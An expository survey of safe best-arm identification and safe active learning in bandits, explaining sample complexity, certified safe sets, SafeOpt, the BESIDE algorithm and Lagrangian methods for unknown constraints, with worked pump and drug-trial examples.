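# Safe best-arm identification and safe active learning under unknown constraints

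## The problem: finding the best safe option without testing an unsafe one

Safe best-arm identification is the task of using noisy trials to find the best option that meets a safety limit, when nobody knows beforehand which options meet it. Suppose an engineer has to choose the running speed of a new pump from 21 settings, 1,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) in steps of 100. Each test run measures the pump's flow and its bearing's vibration, and both readings vary from run to run. An average vibration above 10 millimetres per second ruins the bearing. The engineer wants to find the setting with the highest flow among those within this limit, in as few runs as possible. There is only one pump, so the engineer must avoid testing settings that exceed the limit.

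The same problem arises in medicine. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) starts with the example of a trial of several drugs, each harmless at a low dose but possibly harmful at the higher doses where it begins to work. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) includes electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad choice of electrodes causes pain. In a related task, safe active learning, the goal is to learn which inputs keep the vibration below the limit rather than to find the best input.

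The vocabulary comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. An arm is an option the learner can test, here a speed. Each test, or pull, returns a noisy measurement, which is the arm's true average plus a random error. The threshold is the level that the arm's average safety reading must not cross.

### What a correct answer costs

Most bandit research concerns reward that the learner earns along the way. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial on severely ill patients, where every poor treatment hurts somebody, with the testing of cosmetic creams, where only the cream that finally goes on sale matters. The second situation is pure exploration, in which learning is judged only by the quality of the final answer and the number of tests. This aim conflicts with earning reward along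 the way. A good reward-earning strategy pulls an inferior arm only about as often as the logarithm of the total number of pulls, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that pulling inferior arms so rarely sets a lower bound on the error of the final recommendation. For small or moderate numbers of tests, reward-earning strategies can still give better recommendations. As far as flow goes, the pump engineer is in the same position as the cosmetics tester, because a test with a feeble flow uses up one run and does no other harm.

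Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, describe a strategy as three rules that determine which arm to sample next, when to stop, and what to recommend. In the fixed-confidence setting, the learner decides when to stop, and its recommendation must be correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the true averages are. The number of measurements this takes is the sample complexity.

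Two arms are enough to see where the cost comes from. Let their averages differ by $D$, let each measurement carry bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and split $n$ measurements evenly between them. The difference between the two sample averages then has standard deviation $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The worse arm comes out ahead only if noise overturns a true difference of $D$, which happens with probability at most $\exp(-nD^2/8\sigma^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

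$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{D^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 96 measurements, a difference of 0.1 about 2,400, and a difference of 0.05 about 9,600. Halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements, while cutting the risk of error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by only 2.3.

This calculation fixes $n$ in advance, which assumes the learner knows $D$. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that a learner who doesn't know $D$ can match the formula as $\delta$ shrinks. They also showed that any strategy that meets the error guarantee for every pair of averages needs at least $(8\sigma^2/D^2)\log(1/2.4\delta)$ measurements on average, which is about 1,700 when $D$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05.

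For more than two arms the standard measure of difficulty is a sum over arms,

$$H = \sum_{a} \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the optimality gap, the difference in average reward between the best arm and arm $a$. For the best arm itself, $\Delta_a$ is its lead over the runner-up. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved that with bell-curve noise the optimal cost, per unit of $\log(1/\delta)$, lies between $2\sigma^2 H$ and $4\sigma^2 H$. Take four speeds with average flows of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and noise of standard deviation 1. The sum is $100 + 100 + 4 + 1 = 205$, so 95% confidence costs very roughly 1,200 to 2,500 runs. The two leading speeds account for nearly all of it.

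The same law applies to safety. To decide whether an arm's average vibration is above or below a known limit, the learner compares one sample average with a fixed number. By the calculation above, this takes $(2\sigma^2/G^2)\log(1/\delta)$ measurements, where $G$ is the distance from the arm's average to the limit. $G$ is the absolute value of the safety gap, which is negative for an unsafe arm. An arm almost exactly on the limit therefore takes a very large number of measurements to classify, regardless of its flow.

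### Three requirements under one name

"Safe" can describe the arm the learner finally recommends or the arms it tests, and papers often conflate the two. Safe output requires only that the recommended arm be safe. Safe sampling also requires that, with high probability, every arm tested along the way be safe. A stopping rule that ends testing once the answer is proven is a separate requirement.

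Whether a learner may test unsafe options depends on the consequences. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish feasibility constraints, whose violation has no serious consequence, from safety constraints, whose violation breaks the equipment or kills somebody. The drug-discovery problem of Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, has a feasibility constraint, because the chemist may measure the toxicity of any compound and only has to avoid recommending a toxic one. Kim and colleagues also describe a middle ground, in which the learner has a budget of failures. The learner may be able to tolerate several failures if each is the crash of an expensive simulation, whereas safe sampling allows none.

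Wang and colleagues define safety and correctness separately. An algorithm is δ-safe if, with probability $1-\delta$, every one of its pulls is safe. It is δ-PAC (for "probably approximately correct") if it names the right arm with probability at least $1-\delta$. An algorithm with both properties is δ-PAC safe. Other authors are less careful about this distinction. The main theorem of *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) concerns the arm that the algorithm returns, which has a reward within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best safe arm's and exceeds the safety limit by at most $\epsilon$. It does not guarantee that the arms tested along the way are safe. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) nevertheless lists the paper as work with safety constraints on the exploration phase. It describes *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*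 (2023), by Shang, Barlier and colleagues, the same way, correctly in that case because the constraint applies at every round.

*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) uses a small example to separate verifiable from unverifiable answers. Each of 1,000 positions in a row holds a 1 or a 0. A learner who guesses that all the 1s come first can find where they end by binary search in about 10 looks, and will be right if the guess is right. Proving that there are no exceptions takes all 1,000 looks. On data from a *New Yorker* caption contest with 9,061 entries, a respected algorithm called LUCB needed several million samples to certify a caption that was still far from the best, while an algorithm designed for unverified answers settled on good captions orders of magnitude sooner. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson conclude that designers should aim for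 unverified answers, which seems sensible for captions. The pump engineer might even accept an unproved claim that 1,800 rpm gives the best flow, but would hardly accept an unproved claim that this speed is safe.

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, can stop when the uncertainty about every remaining candidate falls below $\epsilon$. This condition certifies a result within $\epsilon$ of the best option that SafeOpt could safely reach from its starting point, which may not be the best safe option overall. Wang and colleagues call SafeOpt unverifiable because it has no stopping condition which guarantees that the optimum has been found. Their criticism is fair if it refers to the best safe option overall, but not if it means that users never learn when to stop.

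### Why unrelated arms defeat safe sampling

Now suppose that the arms are unrelated, so that testing one reveals nothing about the others. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson point out that the learner must sample every arm to prove that one is near the best, because an arm it has never sampled might be much better. But safe sampling rules out any arm that might be unsafe, so no algorithm can meet both requirements.

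Suppose two pumps behave identically at every speed except 1,800 rpm, which is the best safe speed on pump A but wrecks the bearing on pump B. Until the learner first tries 1,800 rpm, its readings have the same distribution on both pumps, so the probability that it ever tries that speed is also the same. Safe sampling limits this probability to at most $\delta$ on pump B, and therefore on pump A too. But the learner must recommend 1,800 rpm on pump A with probability at least $1-\delta$, so with probability at least $1-2\delta$ it recommends that speed without having tried it. The readings that lead to this recommendation are equally likely on pump B, so there the learner recommends the unsafe speed with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, its chance of error on pump B is at least 90%, when at most 5% is allowed. No learner can therefore meet both the sampling and the recommendation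 requirements on both pumps for any $\delta$ below one third.

Researchers who study unrelated arms accept some unsafe tests and try to keep them few. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a setting where each pull reports damage or no damage. In the strictest version, the learner drops an arm at the first sign of damage. An arm that does damage with probability $p$ then lasts $1/p$ pulls on average, which is two pulls if it fails half the time and a thousand if it fails once in a thousand. Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in such a setting.

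Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) reach a similar result with a different method in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*. Their basic algorithm pulls every arm once at the start and later excludes an arm when the evidence against it is strong enough. In a simulation with four arms and 50,000 rounds, it played unsafe arms about 550 times, while two earlier methods built to limit risk only on average did so at least 8,000 times. They also proved that any algorithm that performs well across all such problems must pull each wrong arm at least a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their motivating example is a clinical trial in which a few patients can tolerate somewhat more nausea than the limit allows, whereas a single bearing could undergo only about one unsafe test.

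### A place to start and a way to move

Safe sampling therefore needs two things that measurements cannot supply: a seed set of options that the learner already knows to be safe, and a structure that lets it use results from tested options to learn about untested ones. Without a seed set, Sui and colleagues note, "we do not even know where to start our exploration". Earlier bandit methods with a hard limit at every round relied on a known safe action and a continuous range of actions along which the learner could move outward, as Chen and colleagues observe of two such methods.

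The seed takes various forms. Wang and colleagues use a low safe dose of each drug. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which classifies research on safe exploration by the assumption that makes it possible, describes a growing body of work that relies on a safe fallback action, often one that meets the constraint by a known margin. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) still assumes a non-empty initial safe set, as SafeOpt did eleven years earlier. *Safety by Design* (2026) does not require prior knowledge of a safe action, but only because its model assumes that the zero action has no cost and is therefore safe.

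The learner uses the seed, the data and the structure to compute the certified safe set, which contains every option that the evidence so far shows to be safe with high probability. It tests only options in this set. A good test enlarges the set, and the learner then repeats the process, though it may never reach every safe option. How quickly the set grows depends on the structure, and three kinds of structure are common.

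The strongest assumption is that the response is linear. In the simplest model of Wang and colleagues, the side effect of drug $i$ at dose $a$ is $a\mu_i$ plus noise, with $\mu_i$ unknown, and a dose is safe when $a\mu_i$ is at most a limit $\gamma$. Tests at one safe dose then give information about all doses of that drug. If the pump's vibration were proportional to its speed, and tests at 1,000 rpm showed an average of at most 5 millimetres per second, the average at 2,000 rpm could be at most 10. Ten new settings would enter the certified safe set at once. Tests at larger doses also give more information, because the signal grows with the dose while the noise stays the same. In the more general version that Shang and colleagues study, safety depends linearly on an unknown vector of parameters, so testing one option can give information about very different options that share its features.

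A Lipschitz constant asks for much less. It is an upper limit $L$ on how fast a function can change per unit of distance:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. Let $f$ be a safety value, with $x$ safe when $f(x) \ge h$. (For the pump, take $f$ to be the limit minus the vibration, and $h$ to be zero.) If $\ell(x)$ is a lower confidence bound on $f(x)$ at a certified option $x$, then every $x'$ with

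$$\ell(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge h$$

is safe too. Suppose that vibration can change by at most 1 millimetre per second for each 100 rpm. The same tests at 1,000 rpm leave a margin of 5 and certify speeds up to 1,500 rpm, half the distance that proportionality gave. If tests at 1,500 rpm then show an average of at most 8, the margin there is 2 and the set grows to 1,700 rpm. Steps shorten as the learner nears the limit, since a test at an option with no margin certifies nothing beyond that option. Too large an $L$ wastes measurements on needlessly short steps, and too small an $L$ voids the guarantee.

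A Gaussian process is a probability model over whole functions, and gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every input, tested or not. It starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. For many common kernels the link is strong between neighbours and weak between distant inputs. With a prior mean of zero, after measurements $y_t = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the posterior mean and variance are

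$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of tested inputs, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each tested input, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance depends on which inputs the learner tested but not on the measured values.

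One measurement is enough to see the formulas at work. Let $k(x,x)=1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, and let a single test return a safety value of 2, with the threshold at zero. At a nearby setting whose kernel value with the tested one is 0.9, the posterior mean is 1.64 and the standard deviation 0.51. At a distant setting with a kernel value of 0.1 they are 0.18 and almost 1, so the test has taught the learner next to nothing there. The confidence interval is

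$$\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x),$$

and with $\beta_t = 2$ its lower end is $0.61$ at the nearby setting and $-1.81$ at the distant one. A learner that certifies an option when the lower end clears the threshold may now test the first and must leave the second alone. It can also feed the lower end into the Lipschitz rule as $\ell(x)$, which is what the original SafeOpt does.

The multiplier of 2 is only for illustration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain why a proof needs a more careful choice: the interval has to contain the true function at all inputs and all times at once, and the true function is a fixed thing, not a random draw from the model. The choice most common in analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms is

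$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could yield about the function. The term $\|f\|_k$ measures how complex $f$ is in the function space that belongs to the kernel, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and since nobody knows $f$, the learner has to put an assumed upper limit in its place, the RKHS norm bound. That assumption directly controls what the learner may test. If it raises $\beta_t$ from 2 to 4 in the example above, the lower end at the nearby setting drops to $-0.42$, and the learner can no longer certify it.

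## Finding the best feasible option when any option may be tested

Suppose the engineer now has an accurate simulator of the pump. A run at 2,800 rpm ruins only a simulated bearing, so the engineer may test any speed in any order. The recommended speed must still respect the vibration limit, because it will be used on a real machine. Since only the recommendation has to be safe, this problem isolates the added difficulty of not knowing which options the limit allows.

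*Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, by Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, studies the problem with linear responses. Each option is described by a known feature vector of $d$ numbers. The learner chooses tests from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$ and its final answer from a finite set $\mathcal{Z}$. Testing $x$ returns a reward reading, $x^\top\theta$ plus noise, and $m$ safety readings, $x^\top\mu_i$ plus noise, where $\theta$ and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ are unknown vectors. A candidate answer $z$ is safe if $z^\top\mu_i \le \gamma$ for every $i$. The two sets may differ, so a chemist, for example, could test single additives and recommend a blend of them.

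The returned candidate may fall short of the best safe one by up to $\epsilon$ in reward, and it may also exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. A user who can't accept any excess can run the algorithm with the limit lowered by $\epsilon$. The reward is then guaranteed only to be within $\epsilon$ of that of the best candidate at least $\epsilon$ below the true limit, which may have a lower reward than the best safe candidate.

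Camilleri and colleagues "allow the learner to query unsafe points during exploration" and list safe exploration as an open problem.

### How BESIDE divides its tests

The algorithm, BESIDE (for "best safe arm identification"), rests on experimental design, which is the choice of how to divide measurements among the available tests. Let $\lambda_x$ be the share of tests that go to $x$, and let $A(\lambda) = \sum_x \lambda_x x x^\top$. After $n$ tests with unit noise, the error in the estimate of $z^\top\mu$ is roughly

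$$\frac{\|z\|_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where } \|z\|_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}^2 = z^\top A(\lambda)^{-1} z.$$

If the arms are unrelated, each with its own coordinate, the squared norm is $1/\lambda_z$, and the error is one over the square root of the number of tests of $z$. If the arms share features, tests of one arm also improve the estimates for others.

BESIDE works in rounds and halves its working tolerance $\epsilon_\ell$ each time until it reaches $\epsilon$. A round has three phases.

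Phase 1 chooses how to divide tests among the arms to estimate the safety gaps. From the previous round's estimates, BESIDE computes a score for each candidate that is large if the candidate is far from the safety limit on either side, or if it is much worse than some arm already certified as safe. It then chooses the division that needs the fewest measurements to bring the error in each candidate's safety value below a small fraction of this score plus $\epsilon_\ell$. A rough estimate is enough for a candidate with a high score, so most measurements go to candidates still in doubt.

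Phase 2 runs these tests and estimates the safety gaps. Earlier methods used ordinary least squares and had to round the design to whole numbers of tests, which can add a number of tests polynomial in $d$ to every round. BESIDE instead draws its tests at random from the design and uses a robust estimator of the mean. Avoiding the extra tests matters for the classification problems below, where $d$ is the number of data points.

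Phase 3 chooses a new design to estimate differences in value. It takes a candidate $\hat y$ that already counts as safe and selects tests that shrink $\|z-\hat y\|_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}$ rather than $\|z\|_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}$. Suppose two blends have nine additives in common and differ in the tenth. The chemist can compare them knowing only what the two differing additives contribute, but needs to know about all ten additives in a blend to certify it as safe. BESIDE then uses the estimated optimality gaps in the next round's scores. After the last round, it makes a final comparison among the candidates that are safe to within the tolerance and returns the best.

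### Unsafe or merely worse

Write $S(z)$ for the safety gap of $z$ and $(u)_+$ for the larger of $u$ and zero. Let $\Delta^{\tilde\epsilon}(z)$ be the difference in reward between $z$ and the best candidate that clears the limit by at least $\tilde\epsilon$. The main theorem of Camilleri and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an answer within the two tolerances. For a single constraint, and leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of tests is at most the sum of a safety term,

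$$\sup_{\tilde\epsilon \ge \epsilon}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\|z\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}\,\log(|\mathcal{Z}|/\delta)}{\left(|S(z)| + (-S(z))_+ + (\Delta^{\tilde\epsilon}(z))_+ + \tilde\epsilon\right)^2},$$

and an optimality term,

$$\sup_{\tilde\epsilon \ge \epsilon}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\|z-z_*\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}\,\log(|\mathcal{Z}|/\delta)}{\left((-S(z))_+ + (\Delta^{\tilde\epsilon}(z))_+ + \tilde\epsilon\right)^2},$$

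where $z_*$ is the best safe candidate.

The safety term reflects how many tests are needed to decide whether each candidate is safe. It is small for a candidate that is far from the limit or clearly worse than a safe alternative, since in the second case its safety no longer matters. The optimality term reflects how many tests are needed to show that each other candidate is worse than $z_*$, and it is small for a candidate that is clearly unsafe. Because the gaps are added in the denominators, the largest gap dominates, and a candidate needs many tests only if every way of ruling it out is hard.

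An example with three unrelated arms shows how many tests this can save. Each test of an arm returns a reward and a safety reading, both with noise of standard deviation 1. The test counts below come from the two formulas in the previous section, with 95% confidence in each conclusion.

| Arm | Average reward | Safety gap | Tests to settle its safety | Tests to show it is worse than A, split between the two arms |
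|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 24 | – |
| B | 0.98 | −0.50 | 24 | 60,000 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.02 | 15,000 | 96 |

A is the best safe arm. The quickest way to rule out B is to show that it is unsafe, which takes 24 tests. C is quickest to rule out by showing that it is worse than A, which takes 48 tests each of A and C. The tests of A also establish that it is safe, so 120 tests are enough in total. A learner that first determines whether every arm is safe needs about 15,000 tests for C alone, and one that first ranks all the arms by reward needs 60,000 to tell A from B.

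A learner could finish in 120 tests only if it were told which proof needs the fewest tests for each arm. BESIDE has to find this out, which adds constants and logarithms to its bound. The bound still scales with $1/0.5^2 + 1/0.5^2 + 1/0.5^2 = 12$, whereas C's safety gap alone would contribute $1/0.02^2 = 2{,}500$. This advantage also depends on the error tolerated in the safety value. If an error of 0.1 were acceptable, a learner that checks safety first could stop testing C after about 600 tests.

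The example also depends on A being easy to certify. If A had a safety gap of 0.02, certifying it would take 15,000 tests. Until then, the algorithm could not drop C for its low reward, because C might be the only safe arm. This is why the theorem uses $\Delta^{\tilde\epsilon}$ rather than the plain optimality gap. A fourth arm with a reward of 0.9 and a safety gap of 0.5 would let the algorithm drop C sooner, since about 150 tests would show that C is worse than this arm. BESIDE uses such intermediate arms as its tolerance shrinks.

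Camilleri and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs to find the exact best safe arm. The bound counts the samples needed to certify the best arm and, for each wrong arm, only those needed for the shorter of the two proofs. BESIDE does not match this bound in general. They suspect that the bound is too low, because it counts only the samples needed by a learner that already knows the answer and has to verify it. A real learner doesn't know which proof will be shorter, and the order in which it examines the arms affects how many samples it needs in total. They conjecture that a different proof technique would give a bound close to the number of samples BESIDE uses, but they don't prove this.

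### The worst case is no harder than without a constraint

If the limit is so loose that every candidate easily meets it, BESIDE's cost matches the known lower bound for ordinary linear best-arm identification, up to lower-order terms. A second corollary covers the worst case when the tests and the candidates are the same set. A classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a design for which $\|z\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}$ is at most $d$ for every candidate at once. Since the denominators in the theorem are never below $\epsilon^2$, the cost is at most of order

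$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log(m|\mathcal{X}|) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

In the worst case, finding the best safe arm is no harder than finding the best arm. An earlier result by Wagenmaker and colleagues shows that linear identification without constraints needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. The hard instance that gives this bound has about $2^d$ arms, so $\log|\mathcal{X}|$ is of order $d$ and BESIDE also needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ samples.

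The constraint can make a particular problem much easier or much harder. A learner facing the three arms above would need 60,000 tests to tell A from B without the constraint, but with it can rule out B in 24. If A's safety gap were 0.02 and B and C both had low rewards, however, the constraint would turn an easy problem into one that takes 15,000 tests.

The number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm, so going from one constraint to a hundred increases the logarithm by only 4.6. This works because every test returns all $m$ safety readings together. In the drug-discovery problem of Cai and Kandasamy, by contrast, the chemist must choose between measuring a compound's performance and measuring one of its feasibility constraints. For each compound, their algorithm keeps a list of the constraints that the compound has not yet been shown to satisfy. It drops a compound when the data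 show that it violates a constraint or performs worse than a compound already known to be feasible. Once one compound is clearly the best performer among those left, the algorithm tests only that compound's remaining constraints until it can return or reject the compound.

### Why a single design is not enough

BESIDE alternates between a design for safety values and a design for differences in reward. Each was already known to be optimal for a simpler problem. The safety design is optimal for finding which options lie below a threshold (level-set estimation), and the difference design is optimal for finding the best arm without constraints. Camilleri and colleagues constructed two small problems that show how much worse an algorithm can do if it uses only one of the designs for simplicity.

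Both problems have two possible tests, each of which measures one coordinate, and two candidates. In the problem that defeats the difference design, the candidates are

$$z_1 = \left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac12\right), \qquad z_2 = \left(\tfrac34,\ \tfrac12+\alpha\right),$$

with $\alpha$ small. The reward is the first coordinate, the safety value is the second, and the limit is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$. So $z_2$ has the higher reward but is just over the limit, and the learner can reject it only by showing that it is unsafe. The candidates differ by $\left(\tfrac12, \alpha\right)$, almost entirely in the first coordinate. The difference design therefore gives the second coordinate only a share $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ of the tests, which is about 2% when $\alpha = 0.01$. Yet the safety of $z_2$ hinges on the second coordinate. An even split would test it about 25 times as often. As $\epsilon$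 shrinks, with $\alpha$ in proportion, a learner restricted to the difference design needs at least of order $1/\epsilon^3$ tests and BESIDE needs about $1/\epsilon^2$.

The other problem has two candidates that are both comfortably safe,

$$z_1 = \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2},\ 0\right), \qquad z_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right),$$

and the reward is half the first coordinate. Here $z_1$ is slightly better, and what makes this hard to establish is the second coordinate, which might contribute to the reward for all the learner knows. Both candidates lie mainly along the first coordinate, so the safety design spends nearly everything there and gives the second a share of order $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, the safety design alone needs at least of order $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ tests, against about $1/\epsilon$ for BESIDE.

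### Savings in practice

Since no earlier algorithm addressed the problem, Camilleri and colleagues built their own baseline, which estimates every arm's safety gap to the desired tolerance and then looks for the best arm among those it found safe. In their first simulation every arm was safe, but the best one was very hard to certify and the second best was easy. BESIDE needed fewer tests than the baseline at every number of arms they tried, and the largest reduction was about twofold, at 100 arms. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, which is coarse for a theory in which all values lie between −1 and 1. This may partly explain why the reduction is so much smaller than in the three-arm example. BESIDE also beat the baseline on randomly generated linear problems, and the difference design on the problem constructed to defeat that design.

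The full algorithm is hard to run at scale. Computing its designs requires solving an optimization problem that may not be convex, and Camilleri and colleagues call their provably efficient procedure for this impractical on large problems. For their experiments with real data, they used a heuristic that is based on the idea of the two designs but isn't covered by the theorem.

Those experiments concern classifiers, programs that sort examples into positive and negative. A test consists of paying for the true label of one example, and a candidate is a whole classifier, written as a vector with a 1 for every example that it marks positive. The constraint limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the examples marked positive. If $\eta$ lists each example's probability of being truly positive, a limit of $q$ on this rate becomes

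$$(\mathbf{1}-\eta)^\top z \le q\,\mathbf{1}^\top z,$$

which is linear in the unknown $\eta$. Asking for a label harms nobody, so the freedom to test anything is realistic here.

In each round, the heuristic adds random noise to the labels collected so far and trains several classifiers, each subject to the constraint. It uses the spread among these classifiers as a proxy for the uncertainty about the right one. It then computes both designs for these classifiers and draws the next examples from an even mixture of the two. The Adult data covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. On this data, the heuristic needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate. On the German Credit data, it also needed about half as many to reach a given precision, which is one minus the false discovery rate. These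 results average only 5 trials for Adult and 25 for German Credit.

### When the best answer is a mixture

If the limit applies to an average, a mixture of arms can be better than any single arm. Suppose one arm has reward 1 and constraint value 2, another has reward 0.5 and constraint value 0, and the average constraint value must be at most 1. The best single arm within the limit has reward 0.5, while using the two arms equally often gives an average reward of 0.75 and an average constraint value of exactly 1. Limiting the average makes sense for budgets, or for the share of a website's recommendations that goes to each kind of film, but less sense for harms that a safe trial elsewhere cannot offset.

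In *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (2024, presented at AISTATS 2026), Das and Basu look for the best mixture of arms when both rewards and costs are unknown. A mixture $\pi$ gives each of $K$ arms a share. Its expected reward is $\mu^\top\pi$, and it is feasible if $A\pi \le 0$, where the matrix $A$ holds the arms' costs relative to the limits. Each pull returns noisy readings of that arm's reward and costs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must name a feasible mixture whose reward is within $r$ of the best. Das and Basu allow this tolerance because small errors in the constraints can move the exact optimum. In one of their examples, an error of 0.005 in a single constraint changes the optimal mixture, and the sample complexity rises to the order of 40,000.

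Their starting point is a lower bound that Carlsson and colleagues proved in 2024 for known constraints. In simplified form, the expected number of pulls is at least $T\log(1/2.4\delta)$, with

$$\frac{1}{T} = \max_{\omega}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \sum_{a} \omega_a\, d(\mu_a, \lambda_a).$$

Here $\omega_a$ is the share of pulls given to arm $a$. The vector $\lambda$ ranges over all mean rewards that would change the answer, and $d(\mu_a,\lambda_a)$ is the information one pull of arm $a$ provides for distinguishing the true means from $\lambda$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $(\mu_a-\lambda_a)^2/2\sigma^2$. The best strategy divides its pulls so that the alternative hardest to distinguish from the truth becomes implausible as quickly as possible.

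When the constraints are unknown, the learner can't tell which mixtures are feasible, and therefore which alternatives matter. Das and Basu use an optimistic feasible set, which contains every mixture allowed by at least one plausible constraint matrix. With high probability, this set includes all the truly feasible mixtures, and it shrinks towards them as data accumulate. An optimistic set is appropriate here because testing a forbidden option does no harm. A learner restricted to safe tests needs a certified safe set instead.

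They then add a price for breaking the estimated constraints. The quantity to optimize becomes

$$\sum_a \omega_a\, d(\mu_a,\lambda_a) - \ell^\top \tilde A\,\omega,$$

where $\tilde A$ is the optimistic estimate of the constraint matrix and the vector $\ell \ge 0$ contains one Lagrange multiplier, or price, for each constraint. Das and Basu proved that the maximization over $\omega$ and the minimization over $\ell$ can change places without changing the result. They also proved an upper limit on the prices, which keeps the search for them manageable.

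The stopping rule compares the evidence so far with a threshold. If arm $a$ has had $N_a$ pulls and its estimated average is $\hat\mu_a$, the learner stops when

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \sum_a N_a\, d(\hat\mu_a,\lambda_a) > \beta(t,\delta),$$

with $\lambda$ now running over the alternatives under the optimistic feasible set. The threshold $\beta$ grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, and it includes an allowance that depends on the number of arms or the number of constraints, whichever is smaller. In the simple case of two arms with $n/2$ pulls each, unit noise and a difference of $D$, the left side is $nD^2/8$. Setting this equal to $\log(1/\delta)$ gives back the two-arm formula of the previous section.

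Das and Basu combine this rule with two ways of choosing the next arm. One of them, LATS (Lagrangian Track and Stop), computes the best shares for the current estimates at every step and pulls the arm furthest below its target share. They proved that, as $\delta$ shrinks, its expected number of pulls is at most about $(1+s)\,T\log(1/\delta)$. Here $s$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest slack, and a slack is the distance between the best mixture and a limit. Slacks of 0.4 and 0.1 give $s=4$ and a bound of $5T\log(1/\delta)$, while slacks of 0.4 and 0.01 give $41T\log(1/\delta)$. The bound is therefore weakest when the best mixture lies close to one of its limits.

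LAGEX (Lagrangian Gamified Explorer) treats the problem as a repeated game, which avoids solving the whole optimization at every step. One player gradually adjusts the shares, and the other responds with the most confusing alternative. The theorem for LAGEX bounds the expected number of pulls in the limit by $T\log(1/\delta)$, without the factor $s$. This bound equals the lower bound for known constraints.

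Read literally, this means that not knowing the constraints requires no extra tests in the limit as $\delta$ shrinks, which is hard to believe in general. Suppose one arm has reward 1 and satisfies the constraint by a margin of 0.02, and another has reward 0 and a margin of 0.5. If the constraint is known, 24 tests are enough to tell which arm has the higher reward. If it is unknown, the learner must also show that the first arm satisfies it, which takes about 15,000 tests at 95% confidence (fewer if $r$ leaves room to mix in some of the second arm). That number also grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, so it doesn't become negligible as $\delta$ shrinks. The lower bound of Camilleri and colleagues includes a term for these extra tests. The bound that LAGEX matches counts only information about rewards, and Das and Basu leave a bound that counts both reward and constraint feedback to future work.

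Their simulations support this. They used seven arms, varied the average reward of the third, and compared LAGEX with algorithms that knew the constraints. Not knowing the constraints added little to the number of pulls when the rewards made the best option hard to identify, but the increase was noticeable when they made it easy. Among the algorithms that had to learn the constraints, LAGEX needed the fewest pulls in both cases.

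Das and Basu also tested the algorithms on 12 films from the IMDB data, with at most 30% of the weight on action films and at least 30% on family films and dramas. LAGEX again did best among the algorithms that had to learn the constraints. Despite its more elaborate tracking, LATS performed indistinguishably from pulling all the arms equally often.

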